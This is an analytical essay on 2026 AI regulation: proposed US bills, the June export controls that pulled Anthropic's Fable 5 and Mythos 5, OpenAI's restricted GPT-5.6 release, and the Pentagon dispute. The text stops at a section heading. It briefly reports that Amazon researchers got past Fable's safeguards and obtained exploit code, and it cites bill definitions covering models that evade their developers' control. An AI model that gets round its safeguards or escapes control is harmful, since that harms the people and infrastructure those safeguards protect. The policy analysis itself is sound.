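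The others are proposals. The FRONTIER Act is by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it in Congress, where it leaked in October 2026. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz is missing because, according to Semafor, its sponsors had not released the text by 10 September. Cruz described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

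| Rule | What brings a model under it | What officials can do | Criteria | Appeal | Who is limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules, 2022–23 | Influence on the public | Withhold registration | Published, partly political | No special procedure | Public services, which must also police users |
| US encryption controls, to 1999 | Strength of the encryption | Refuse an export licence | Vague | Very little | Exporters and authors |
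| Biden's order, 2023 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biology) | Demand reports | Published | Ordinary courts | Developers |
| "Woke AI" order, 2025 | Sale to a federal agency | Refuse or end a contract | Published, based on viewpoint | Ordinary contract disputes | Vendors |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations | Sue for fines | Published | A court decides | Developers |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 operations, or designation | Require changes or withdrawal | Published, broad | Reassessment, then EU courts | Developers |
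| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | Suspend a model in an emergency | Partly published | Hearing, then a court | Developers; sometimes chosen groups of users |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 operations | Fine developers that avoid testing | Classified tests | No special procedure | Developers |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic harm, for a block | Ask a court to block a model | Set by statute | A court decides first | Developers |
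| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 operations, adjustable | Refuse a charter or a release | For a new department to write | None in the sponsors' summary | Developers and their staff |

### Computing power, damage and opinions

Biden's order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, starting at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. These models work with gene or protein sequences, so the provision would have been no use for controlling political speech. It is good evidence that the drafters were worried about engineered diseases.

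The American state and federal bills mostly define the danger by the number of victims or the dollar value of the damage. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk means that a model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition excludes information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. A commerce secretary would find it very hard to apply this definition to an unwelcome answer about immigration.

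Europe's definition is looser. A CSIS comparison with the American state bills found that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Manipulation is a reasonable concern if a chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, but deciding whether a model has manipulated voters or only persuaded them requires a political judgement, unlike deciding whether it has broken into a bank.

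The July 2025 order is the American text closest to China's AI rules. It lets agencies buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The ideas it lists as examples of bias include critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism, and none are right-wing. A general rule against slanted answers could be neutral, but one that names only ideas held by the administration's opponents targets their viewpoint.

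The order is much narrower than China's measures. It applies only to federal purchases and states that the federal government should hesitate to regulate the models companies sell to everyone else. It also directs the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing information such as the instructions they give the model, and to allow exceptions for national security systems. A company may still prefer to adjust its main model rather than build a separate one for the government, in which case ordinary users would also get the adjusted answers.

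The order is evidence that the administration cares what models say, but it is weaker evidence that the 2026 restrictions were also meant to influence what they say. An administration willing to publish its political demands in an order has somewhat less need to disguise them as a hacking test. However, the order gave it power only over vendors, while a test would reach every major developer.

Some definitions in the Sanders and Casar bill are vague even though they concern capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as an AI able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". "Overthrowing" is clear enough, but governments have often described their critics' work as "undermining" them. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that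 the bill would ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive people. Any good chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, so a strict reading would cover models already on sale. The sponsors presumably meant something narrower, which the department would have to define.

### How freely officials can decide

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would give officials the most discretion. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and its final approval before each public release. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to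 Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the department's secretary could move the threshold as the technology advanced, and that companies would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure.

Under those terms, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty. Unless Congress wrote an exception, complete access to a company's computers might include access to its users' conversations, which is roughly what the Clipper chip was meant to give the government.

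Each of these powers nonetheless has a straightforward safety reason. If a system could become uncontrollable during training, inspectors would need to see it before release. A threshold that nobody could change would soon be out of date. Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum prison sentence they propose to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons, and someone who accepts that comparison will consider a charter a fairly modest requirement.

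The FRONTIER Act gives officials much less discretion, and in one respect probably too little. The commerce department could raise the 10^26 threshold but never lower it. The bill requires officials to take account of better algorithms when they set the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing. A drafter might rule out lowering the threshold out of greater fear of officials than of models, or to reassure start-ups.

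The Hawley and Blumenthal bill relies more on secrecy. An unofficial summary by Congress Docket describes standardised, classified tests in the Energy Department and fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The department would then recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the department would also provide options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Providing these options would not give anyone the power to nationalise anything.

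In June 2026, OpenAI proposed another way to limit officials. It accepted compulsory government evaluation before release but gave the evaluator no power to block the model. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the developer could also go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so a short-staffed agency could not enforce much. This arrangement would give little power to an official who wanted leverage or to one who had found a real danger.

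### Emergency orders and the right to object

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and most of its safeguards apply to that power. The secretary would have to give written reasons, describe anything the company could do to fix the problem, and lift the order once the company had met the order's conditions. The order could block only particular groups from using the model, so the secretary could bar foreign users, as the government did in June 2026.

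The timetable would work like this:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. The secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless a final order replaces it.
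4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Courts normally could not review the provisional order until there was a final one. A company might therefore lose about six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the secretary had the facts right. The secretary could also choose the officer who conducted the hearing. Because the strongest model in this industry changes every few months, losing six weeks of sales is enough to punish a company.

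The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself, or the secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. The exception does not clearly cover a company that accepts the power but says the secretary used it to punish criticism. Such a company would apparently have to wait for the final order, which a federal court could set aside as arbitrary or unlawful. If Congress wanted to guard against political control, it could easily add an early hearing for that complaint.

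The publication requirements also have gaps. The secretary would have to publish final orders and explain any redactions, but provisional orders would go only to congressional committees, within three days. The secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before making a formal finding only if the department had already published methods for one, and the section on emergency orders does not require the department to publish any.

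The clause that would restrain a president most makes the emergency procedure "the exclusive means" by which federal officials may restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill's text names the president among those officials and lets a company sue over any action that bypasses the procedure. Someone seeking informal power over AI companies would probably not write such a clause. However, it applies only to actions based, wholly or in substantial part, on imminent catastrophic risk. A president who said he was protecting foreign policy or military supplies could argue that it did not apply.

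European companies have slower and more ordinary protections. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk category, ask for a reassessment six months after the Commission designates it, and challenge decisions in the EU's courts. The Commission must publish a list of designated models. Because the Commission can require a company to withdraw a model, these protections matter as much in the EU as they would in the United States.

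### Anthropic's draft and the cost of restraint

Anthropic's draft protects developers from officials better than any of the other proposals. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it presented a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The commerce department would have to persuade a federal court first, and no other agency or official could suspend the model.

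If political control were the only concern, the draft would be nearly ideal, but safety advocates hated it. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. The draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

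A rule that gives officials no room to abuse their power may also give them little room to protect the public. Not every limit on officials is a sign of good faith, because a company that expects to be regulated has its own reasons for wanting the regulator's power to be weak.

Anthropic seems to have changed its mind about those powers. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wanted regulators to be able to update rules as the technology changed. Its June 2026 policy framework called for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Khan dates that framework to 10 June, eight days after OpenAI's, so the government forced Anthropic's models off the market two days after the company had asked for a regulator with roughly that power. The draft that leaked in October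 was far more suspicious of officials.

Hashim thinks this is the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a more technical explanation from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who replied that the draft put the June ideas into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. Cimino has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough". The timing fits Hashim's account well. If he is right, heavy-handed use of a security power made one of the industry's main supporters of regulation want less of it.

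### Developers, users and the states

Nearly all these rules regulate model developers rather than users. This is modest evidence against the empowered-public argument, because a government afraid of what citizens might do with AI could license users, require them to show identification, or record what they asked. China comes closer to regulating users, since its 2023 measures require providers to act against users who break the law with a chatbot and report them to the authorities.

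Limits on developers also restrict users indirectly, because people can't use a model that a company like OpenAI may not build or release. The encryption rules applied to exporters and authors but were meant to affect people sending messages. SB 53 restricts users the least because it gives the state no power to block a model's release. It requires disclosure and incident reports, usually within 15 days according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

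Another sign of who would gain power is whether a federal law leaves any to the states. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from setting their own disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting requirements for developers on catastrophic risks. They could still protect children, enforce consumer and civil rights laws against businesses that use AI, and decide what their own agencies buy. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft that preceded the bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping override of state laws.

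Khan is more worried about timing. If Congress cancelled state laws before the federal evaluators had working methods, then for a while neither system would function. Concentrating decisions in one office also makes that office more useful to anyone who wants to misuse it, even if Congress only meant to spare companies fifty sets of rules.

### Neutral words and selective enforcement

A neutrally worded rule is weak evidence of how officials will use it. The classic Supreme Court example is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building, which looked like a fire precaution in a city built largely of wood. The city's board refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of about 80 others. The Court found unlawful discrimination even though the ordinance's wording was neutral.

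A commerce secretary could use the FRONTIER Act in the same way, by suspending a critic's model for true and well-written reasons while never investigating a rival's equally dangerous model. The San Francisco board's selective enforcement was visible in the numbers, but there are so few frontier developers that a pattern might never become visible.

Drafters could make such favouritism easier to detect by requiring officials to run the same assessment on every comparable model and keep the results. The FRONTIER Act would help a little by requiring the secretary to report to Congress twice a year on each emergency order, but the reports would not have to mention models for which the secretary chose not to issue one.

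The mild wording of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act may also reflect lobbying, or compromise over what companies would accept, as much as the sponsors' respect for free speech. Legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from both bills. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and the governor vetoed it. CSIS notes that the strictest state proposals failed and that those that passed resemble existing industry practice.

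### Discretion and uncertainty

Broad discretion is not strong evidence of bad intentions, because honest drafters have often had no better option. Khan observes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself. Without one, a legislator cannot write an exact rule about either. The same problem arises outside AI. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later officials still had no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

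Khan accepts that regulators need to adapt but adds that "adaptive" also means "discretionary". She argues that a body that keeps revising its standards is open to influence from the companies that understand the technology best. Her remedy is ordinary administrative law, under which officials propose a change in public, invite comments, and explain their decisions. The FRONTIER Act uses that procedure for its regulations. The procedure is too slow for emergencies, which is a good reason for emergency powers to expire quickly.

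One way to tell honest vagueness from dishonest vagueness is to ask whether better science would make the term clearer. "Loss of control" is vague today, but researchers may learn to test for it, and drafters could then replace the phrase with a measurement. No experiment will settle which ideas count as "ideological dogmas", a phrase in the July 2025 order. Europe's term "manipulation" falls in between, because researchers can measure how far a chatbot changes people's minds but not whether it was wrong to change them.

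By that test, most of the discretion in the American safety bills is forgivable. The encryption rules would also have done fairly well, because key length is easy to measure. But they let officials refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security and foreign policy, and the judges in Bernstein objected to that freedom, not to any uncertainty about mathematics. In AI bills too, a precise threshold settles only which companies have to deal with the government. How officials may treat those companies depends on the clauses about reasons, deadlines and appeals, which get much less public attention.

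## The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and the approvals that followed

Ten days after President Trump signed an order that said it did not create a licensing requirement for AI models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before foreigners could use two of its models. Anthropic withdrew both for 19 days, and OpenAI then held back its next model at the White House's request. No other American restriction on frontier AI is documented in as much detail, but most of that detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in defending its models.

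### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's lead in technology. The order gave officials 60 days to develop the classified hacking test and design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

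PBS and others described the 30 days as a review before public release. Under the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. The order does not limit how long those partners may have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

A draft from May set the period at 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press, and the final text cut it to 30. RUSI asks whether 30 days is the minimum a cyber review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable". A cut of two thirds within a few weeks suggests that officials were bargaining.

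The disclaimer, in section 3(c), rules out reading that section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, so he gave up little. The disclaimer applies only to its own section, so it left the Commerce Department's existing powers over exports unchanged. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue over a breach.

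According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's stated purpose was to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. Much of the order fits that purpose. It directs agencies to secure their own systems, sets up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and promises defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Those parts would have been of little use to an official who only wanted leverage over AI companies.

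### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards the company had used, including smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

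Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, cites reports that Amazon shared its findings with the administration and that the White House became worried about China's access to the model. Amazon sells Fable through its cloud service, so it had no obvious reason to want the model withdrawn.

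Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had also "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models". Anthropic did not pause the release.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick barring foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for the company. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

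In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that recalling every model with this kind of weakness would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has a stake in the result, but its claim is specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to check, and the government has not publicly given a technical reply.

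Officials may have had a better reason to worry than the flaws themselves. Fable is Mythos with extra safeguards, so a method that got past them for a minor task might, with more work, have unlocked the rest of what Mythos can do, and nobody could rule that out on 12 June. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, an article for the national security site Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call the controls a mistake but accept that a Mythos-class model whose guardrails had failed could give an attacker real advantages against banks and infrastructure.

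They add that the United States had never applied export controls to an AI model, as opposed to the chips that train it. The legal basis was doubtful. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the country. But someone who uses a chatbot receives only its answers, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that Lutnick's letter, which required a licence for the models themselves, did not identify any answers that the rules control. The essay also notes that the export agency has said that potential access does not amount to a release. Anthropic complied and negotiated.

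Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that four days later Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

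### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The offices were still building the testing framework. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

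OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies. It had been previewing the model with officials for a month and expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not anticipated such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

Accounts of how the government chose those companies differ a little. The Decoder reports that Altman told his staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Fortune also reports that OpenAI said the government had approved the first users. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), uses milder words, describing trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sharing a list with officials does not necessarily give them the power to reject companies on it. OpenAI did not disclose the companies' names or what kinds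 of organisation they were.

Altman called the limited release "bad news" when he announced it. OpenAI argued in its post that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. But The Information reported that Altman also told staff that complying with the request was the best way to get the model widely released soon.

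The testing centre CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the company had approval, and the broad release followed the next day.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that people had wondered since 12 June whether the administration was singling out Anthropic or setting a policy for the whole industry. He thought the news about OpenAI answered the question.

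Before his October Lawfare article on the framework's unanswered questions, Adam Conner had made the fullest argument that the government was in effect licensing AI models, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank that published it. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that several steps together did. The administration set secret standards, influenced who got early access, took one company's models off the market and then decided when another company could release its own. He thinks OpenAI agreed to the request partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

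In July, the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the opposite political direction. It called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and judged it worse than a formal one, because an informal decision leaves nothing to trace or dispute. It also warned that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic, however, had by its own account spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the government, but reportedly refused a pause. If so, other companies may have learned that cooperating with the tests is not enough.

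RUSI is more concerned about bargaining power, because without a shared standard each laboratory negotiates alone. It also objects that "trusted partner" is a political label used in place of a technical one. A published standard would at least give every company the same rules to cite when it thought officials had asked for too much.

Dean Ball attributes the delays to something less sinister, the lack of a safety standard for approving releases. An official who approves a model without one will be blamed if the model helps someone attack a hospital, but few people will blame the official for a three-week delay. On this account, the incentive to delay can lead to licensing without anyone planning it.

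The government denies that it licenses models. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said it was not overseeing AI models because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". It also said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. On a strict reading, the denial is defensible, because no rule requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model to Americans, the export controls lasted 18 days, and OpenAI could legally have ignored the request.

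But OpenAI may not have felt free to ignore it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said that Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI had watched Anthropic lose its two best products on a Friday evening, so it would have taken such a warning seriously. "De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes June and early July. The claim would look weaker if a developer released a comparable model over officials' objections and faced no consequences.

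Graylin and Rosenwasser think the administration should replace these interventions with open rules at home and stop trying to deny the best models to foreigners. They point out that China had registered more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025, so review before release need not stop an industry from growing. China is an awkward example because its reviewers also check political content, but it does support their narrower point about speed.

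None of this settles why officials acted, because someone who sincerely feared hackers might also want a licensing system.

### What prompted the controls

Amazon's report is the sort of trigger we would expect if shared security concerns were behind the restrictions, and it came from a company with no known grievance against Anthropic. The report would be stronger evidence for that explanation if the reported bypass had exposed a capability that weaker models lack.

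There was also a quarrel with the company, which is the trigger that the political-control explanation predicts. The Pentagon had been trying to exclude Anthropic since February, and the company had just declined to pause its release. RUSI interprets the sequence as a public display of what Washington could do to an AI lab. Because both kinds of trigger were present, the timing is weaker evidence for either explanation than it first appears.

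The scope of the controls is harder to explain by the bypass alone. If the Commerce Department had been worried only about the reported weakness, it could have asked Anthropic to suspend Fable until it had a fix. The department also restricted Mythos 5, which was available only to selected organisations. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards than Fable, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave those organisations nothing new. The department also denied access to Anthropic's foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures suggesting that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, though many of them will since have become citizens.

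The innocent explanation is that officials were in a hurry and used the power they had. Export law works by nationality, and a lawyer drafting a letter on a Friday afternoon might name both models because they were the same system. The letter also left American citizens free to use the models. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, which officials may or may not have foreseen. Export controls would have been an odd choice if the aim was to weaken the American public.

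### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

OpenAI got easier terms.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's act | Export licence requirement | Request |
| When it came | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody | About 20 companies |
| Time until general access | 19 days | 13 days |

The government treated Anthropic worse than OpenAI, as it would if it were punishing a critic. But OpenAI agreed to wait and Anthropic reportedly did not, and any regulator will use a legal order sooner against a company that has refused a request. Officials also had a report of a bypass in Fable, and no similar report about GPT-5.6 had come to light.

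It is unclear when the administration asked Anthropic to pause. If it asked before 9 June, Anthropic released the models over the government's objection, which would contradict Axios's report that GPT-5.6 was the first model officials had tried to restrict before launch. If it asked afterwards, Anthropic had at most three days to respond before the letter arrived, and the harsher treatment looks more like punishment.

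Officials left GPT-5.5 on sale although, by Anthropic's account, it could find the same flaws as Fable. That fits poorly with a rule based on dangerous ability, unless officials were worried about what else Fable could do. But they also left Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 on sale, which suggests they were not simply trying to hurt the company, since they could have found a reason to restrict that model too.

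On balance, the unequal treatment slightly favours the political-control explanation, though the limits on OpenAI count against a pure vendetta.

### Who had access during the restrictions

Anthropic described a withdrawal for all customers, without an exception for government. If the withdrawal was complete, federal agencies also lost Fable and Mythos 5 for two weeks. They could presumably have kept using Anthropic's earlier models, including Mythos Preview.

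From 26 June, federal agencies and selected companies had Mythos 5, while the public still had no access to Fable. This order modestly favours the security explanation, because defenders, including private companies, got the strongest tool first and the public regained access to Fable within days. Mythos 5 had also never been on general sale, so officials were not keeping for themselves a model the public used to have.

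How the agencies used the model would be better evidence, but outsiders don't know. The names of the companies approved for GPT-5.6 would also help, but they aren't public. Conner imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that anyone has done this. If the list consisted of banks, hospitals and software companies, publishing it would easily answer him, though attackers might also learn who had the model and who did not.

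### Open-weight models

The June order does not mention open-weight models. According to press reports, the framework exempts them, but it is unpublished, so the exemption's terms and any exceptions are unknown.

In Anthropic's tests, the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable, which makes the exemption look strange on security grounds. The day after the withdrawal, the Chinese company Z.ai released another open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own machines. Foreigners who lost Fable therefore had alternatives within a day, even if these were weaker.

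The exemption has a simple innocent explanation, which is that Washington cannot recall a file people have already downloaded, especially one from a Chinese company. But the exemption would be about as useful to officials who wanted influence over a few large companies, so it hardly favours either explanation.

### The unpublished framework

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework. On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration asking for information, according to the law firm Spencer Fane and Conner. The administration reportedly finished the framework early that month but declined to publish it. In November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

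The order calls for a "classified benchmarking process", meaning the hacking test, but does not require officials to classify the framework for dealing with developers. Officials therefore chose to keep the procedure secret. That choice is much harder to justify on security grounds than keeping the test secret, and it is the strongest evidence in the case for the political-control explanation.

Lack of preparation was a plausible excuse in June. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that Trump's officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. PYMNTS quotes him calling the result an "almost vibes-based system". Khan is a critic from the other party, but his explanation is more charitable to the administration than most, because it attributes the problem to incompetence alone.

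The excuse was weak by November, since officials had had five months to write something down and had reportedly finished the document in August. They may still have had ordinary reasons for keeping it private, such as protecting companies' confidential information or keeping room to change the rules as models improve. Protecting confidential information would justify redactions. Wanting room to change the rules is more troubling, because officials would behave much the same whether their reasons for wanting it were good or bad.

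### How the restrictions ended

The controls on Fable and Mythos 5 ended soon after Anthropic blocked the reported technique. As far as is publicly known, officials did not raise a new objection or make the licence requirement permanent. They also lifted the controls while the Pentagon dispute continued, although keeping them would have put more pressure on the company. This is what one would expect if security was the motive, and it is the best evidence in the case for that explanation.

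Anthropic reports that CAISI's testers found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the testers thought that of the old safeguards, the technical case for removing Fable from sale was weaker than officials had thought. Lifting the controls after learning this would still be a reasonable response to evidence. RUSI reports that Trump said after the G7 summit in mid-June that the company was no longer a national security threat, but the controls stayed in place for almost two more weeks. Either the president was talking about something other than the models, or the Commerce Department was waiting for the new safeguards regardless of what he said.

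On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with them, and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. It is unclear whether officials demanded any of this as a condition for ending the controls. None of the published promises concerns what Claude may say about politics, but a company that had agreed to such a demand would be unlikely to announce it.

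The promises go further than the June order, which requested voluntary access and did not cover computing power. But Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years and had publicly asked for a regulator that could block unsafe models, so it may have conceded little beyond what it was already willing to give.

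## Two courts on the Pentagon's motives for excluding Anthropic

Two federal courts have disagreed about why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in early 2026. In August a trial judge in California found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public. Four weeks later a divided appeals court in Washington found that officials had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

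Lawsuits provide unusually good evidence of motive because officials have to hand over some of their working papers and a judge has to decide which reason led the government to act. In California, the Pentagon put its whole administrative record on the public docket. This file of documents behind its decision includes emails between the two negotiators. The judge also asked a government lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

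### The quarrel over two uses of Claude

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the quarrel. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout that time, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or block a use that broke the terms.

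In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. From December to early March he exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

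Both sides also argued in public. In January Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract, while Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in surveillance and weapons. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the wording. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and the Pentagon's partners. That label is meant for suppliers who might let someone sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

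Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

### The test for retaliation

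The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for protected speech. A company that claims they did so has to prove three things:

1. It engaged in protected speech.
2. The government took action against it serious enough to matter. In Lin's version of the test, the action must be one that would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak.
3. The speech caused the action. In Lin's version, it is enough that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor".

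Even then, as in *Mt. Healthy*, the government wins if it shows that it would have, not just could have, done the same thing without the speech.

Both courts accepted the first two points, so the case depended on the third, causation. This was hard to judge because Amodei's statement of 26 February both publicly criticized the Pentagon and refused its terms. Anyone who reacted angrily the next day might have been responding to the criticism or the refusal.

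### Judge Lin's two rulings

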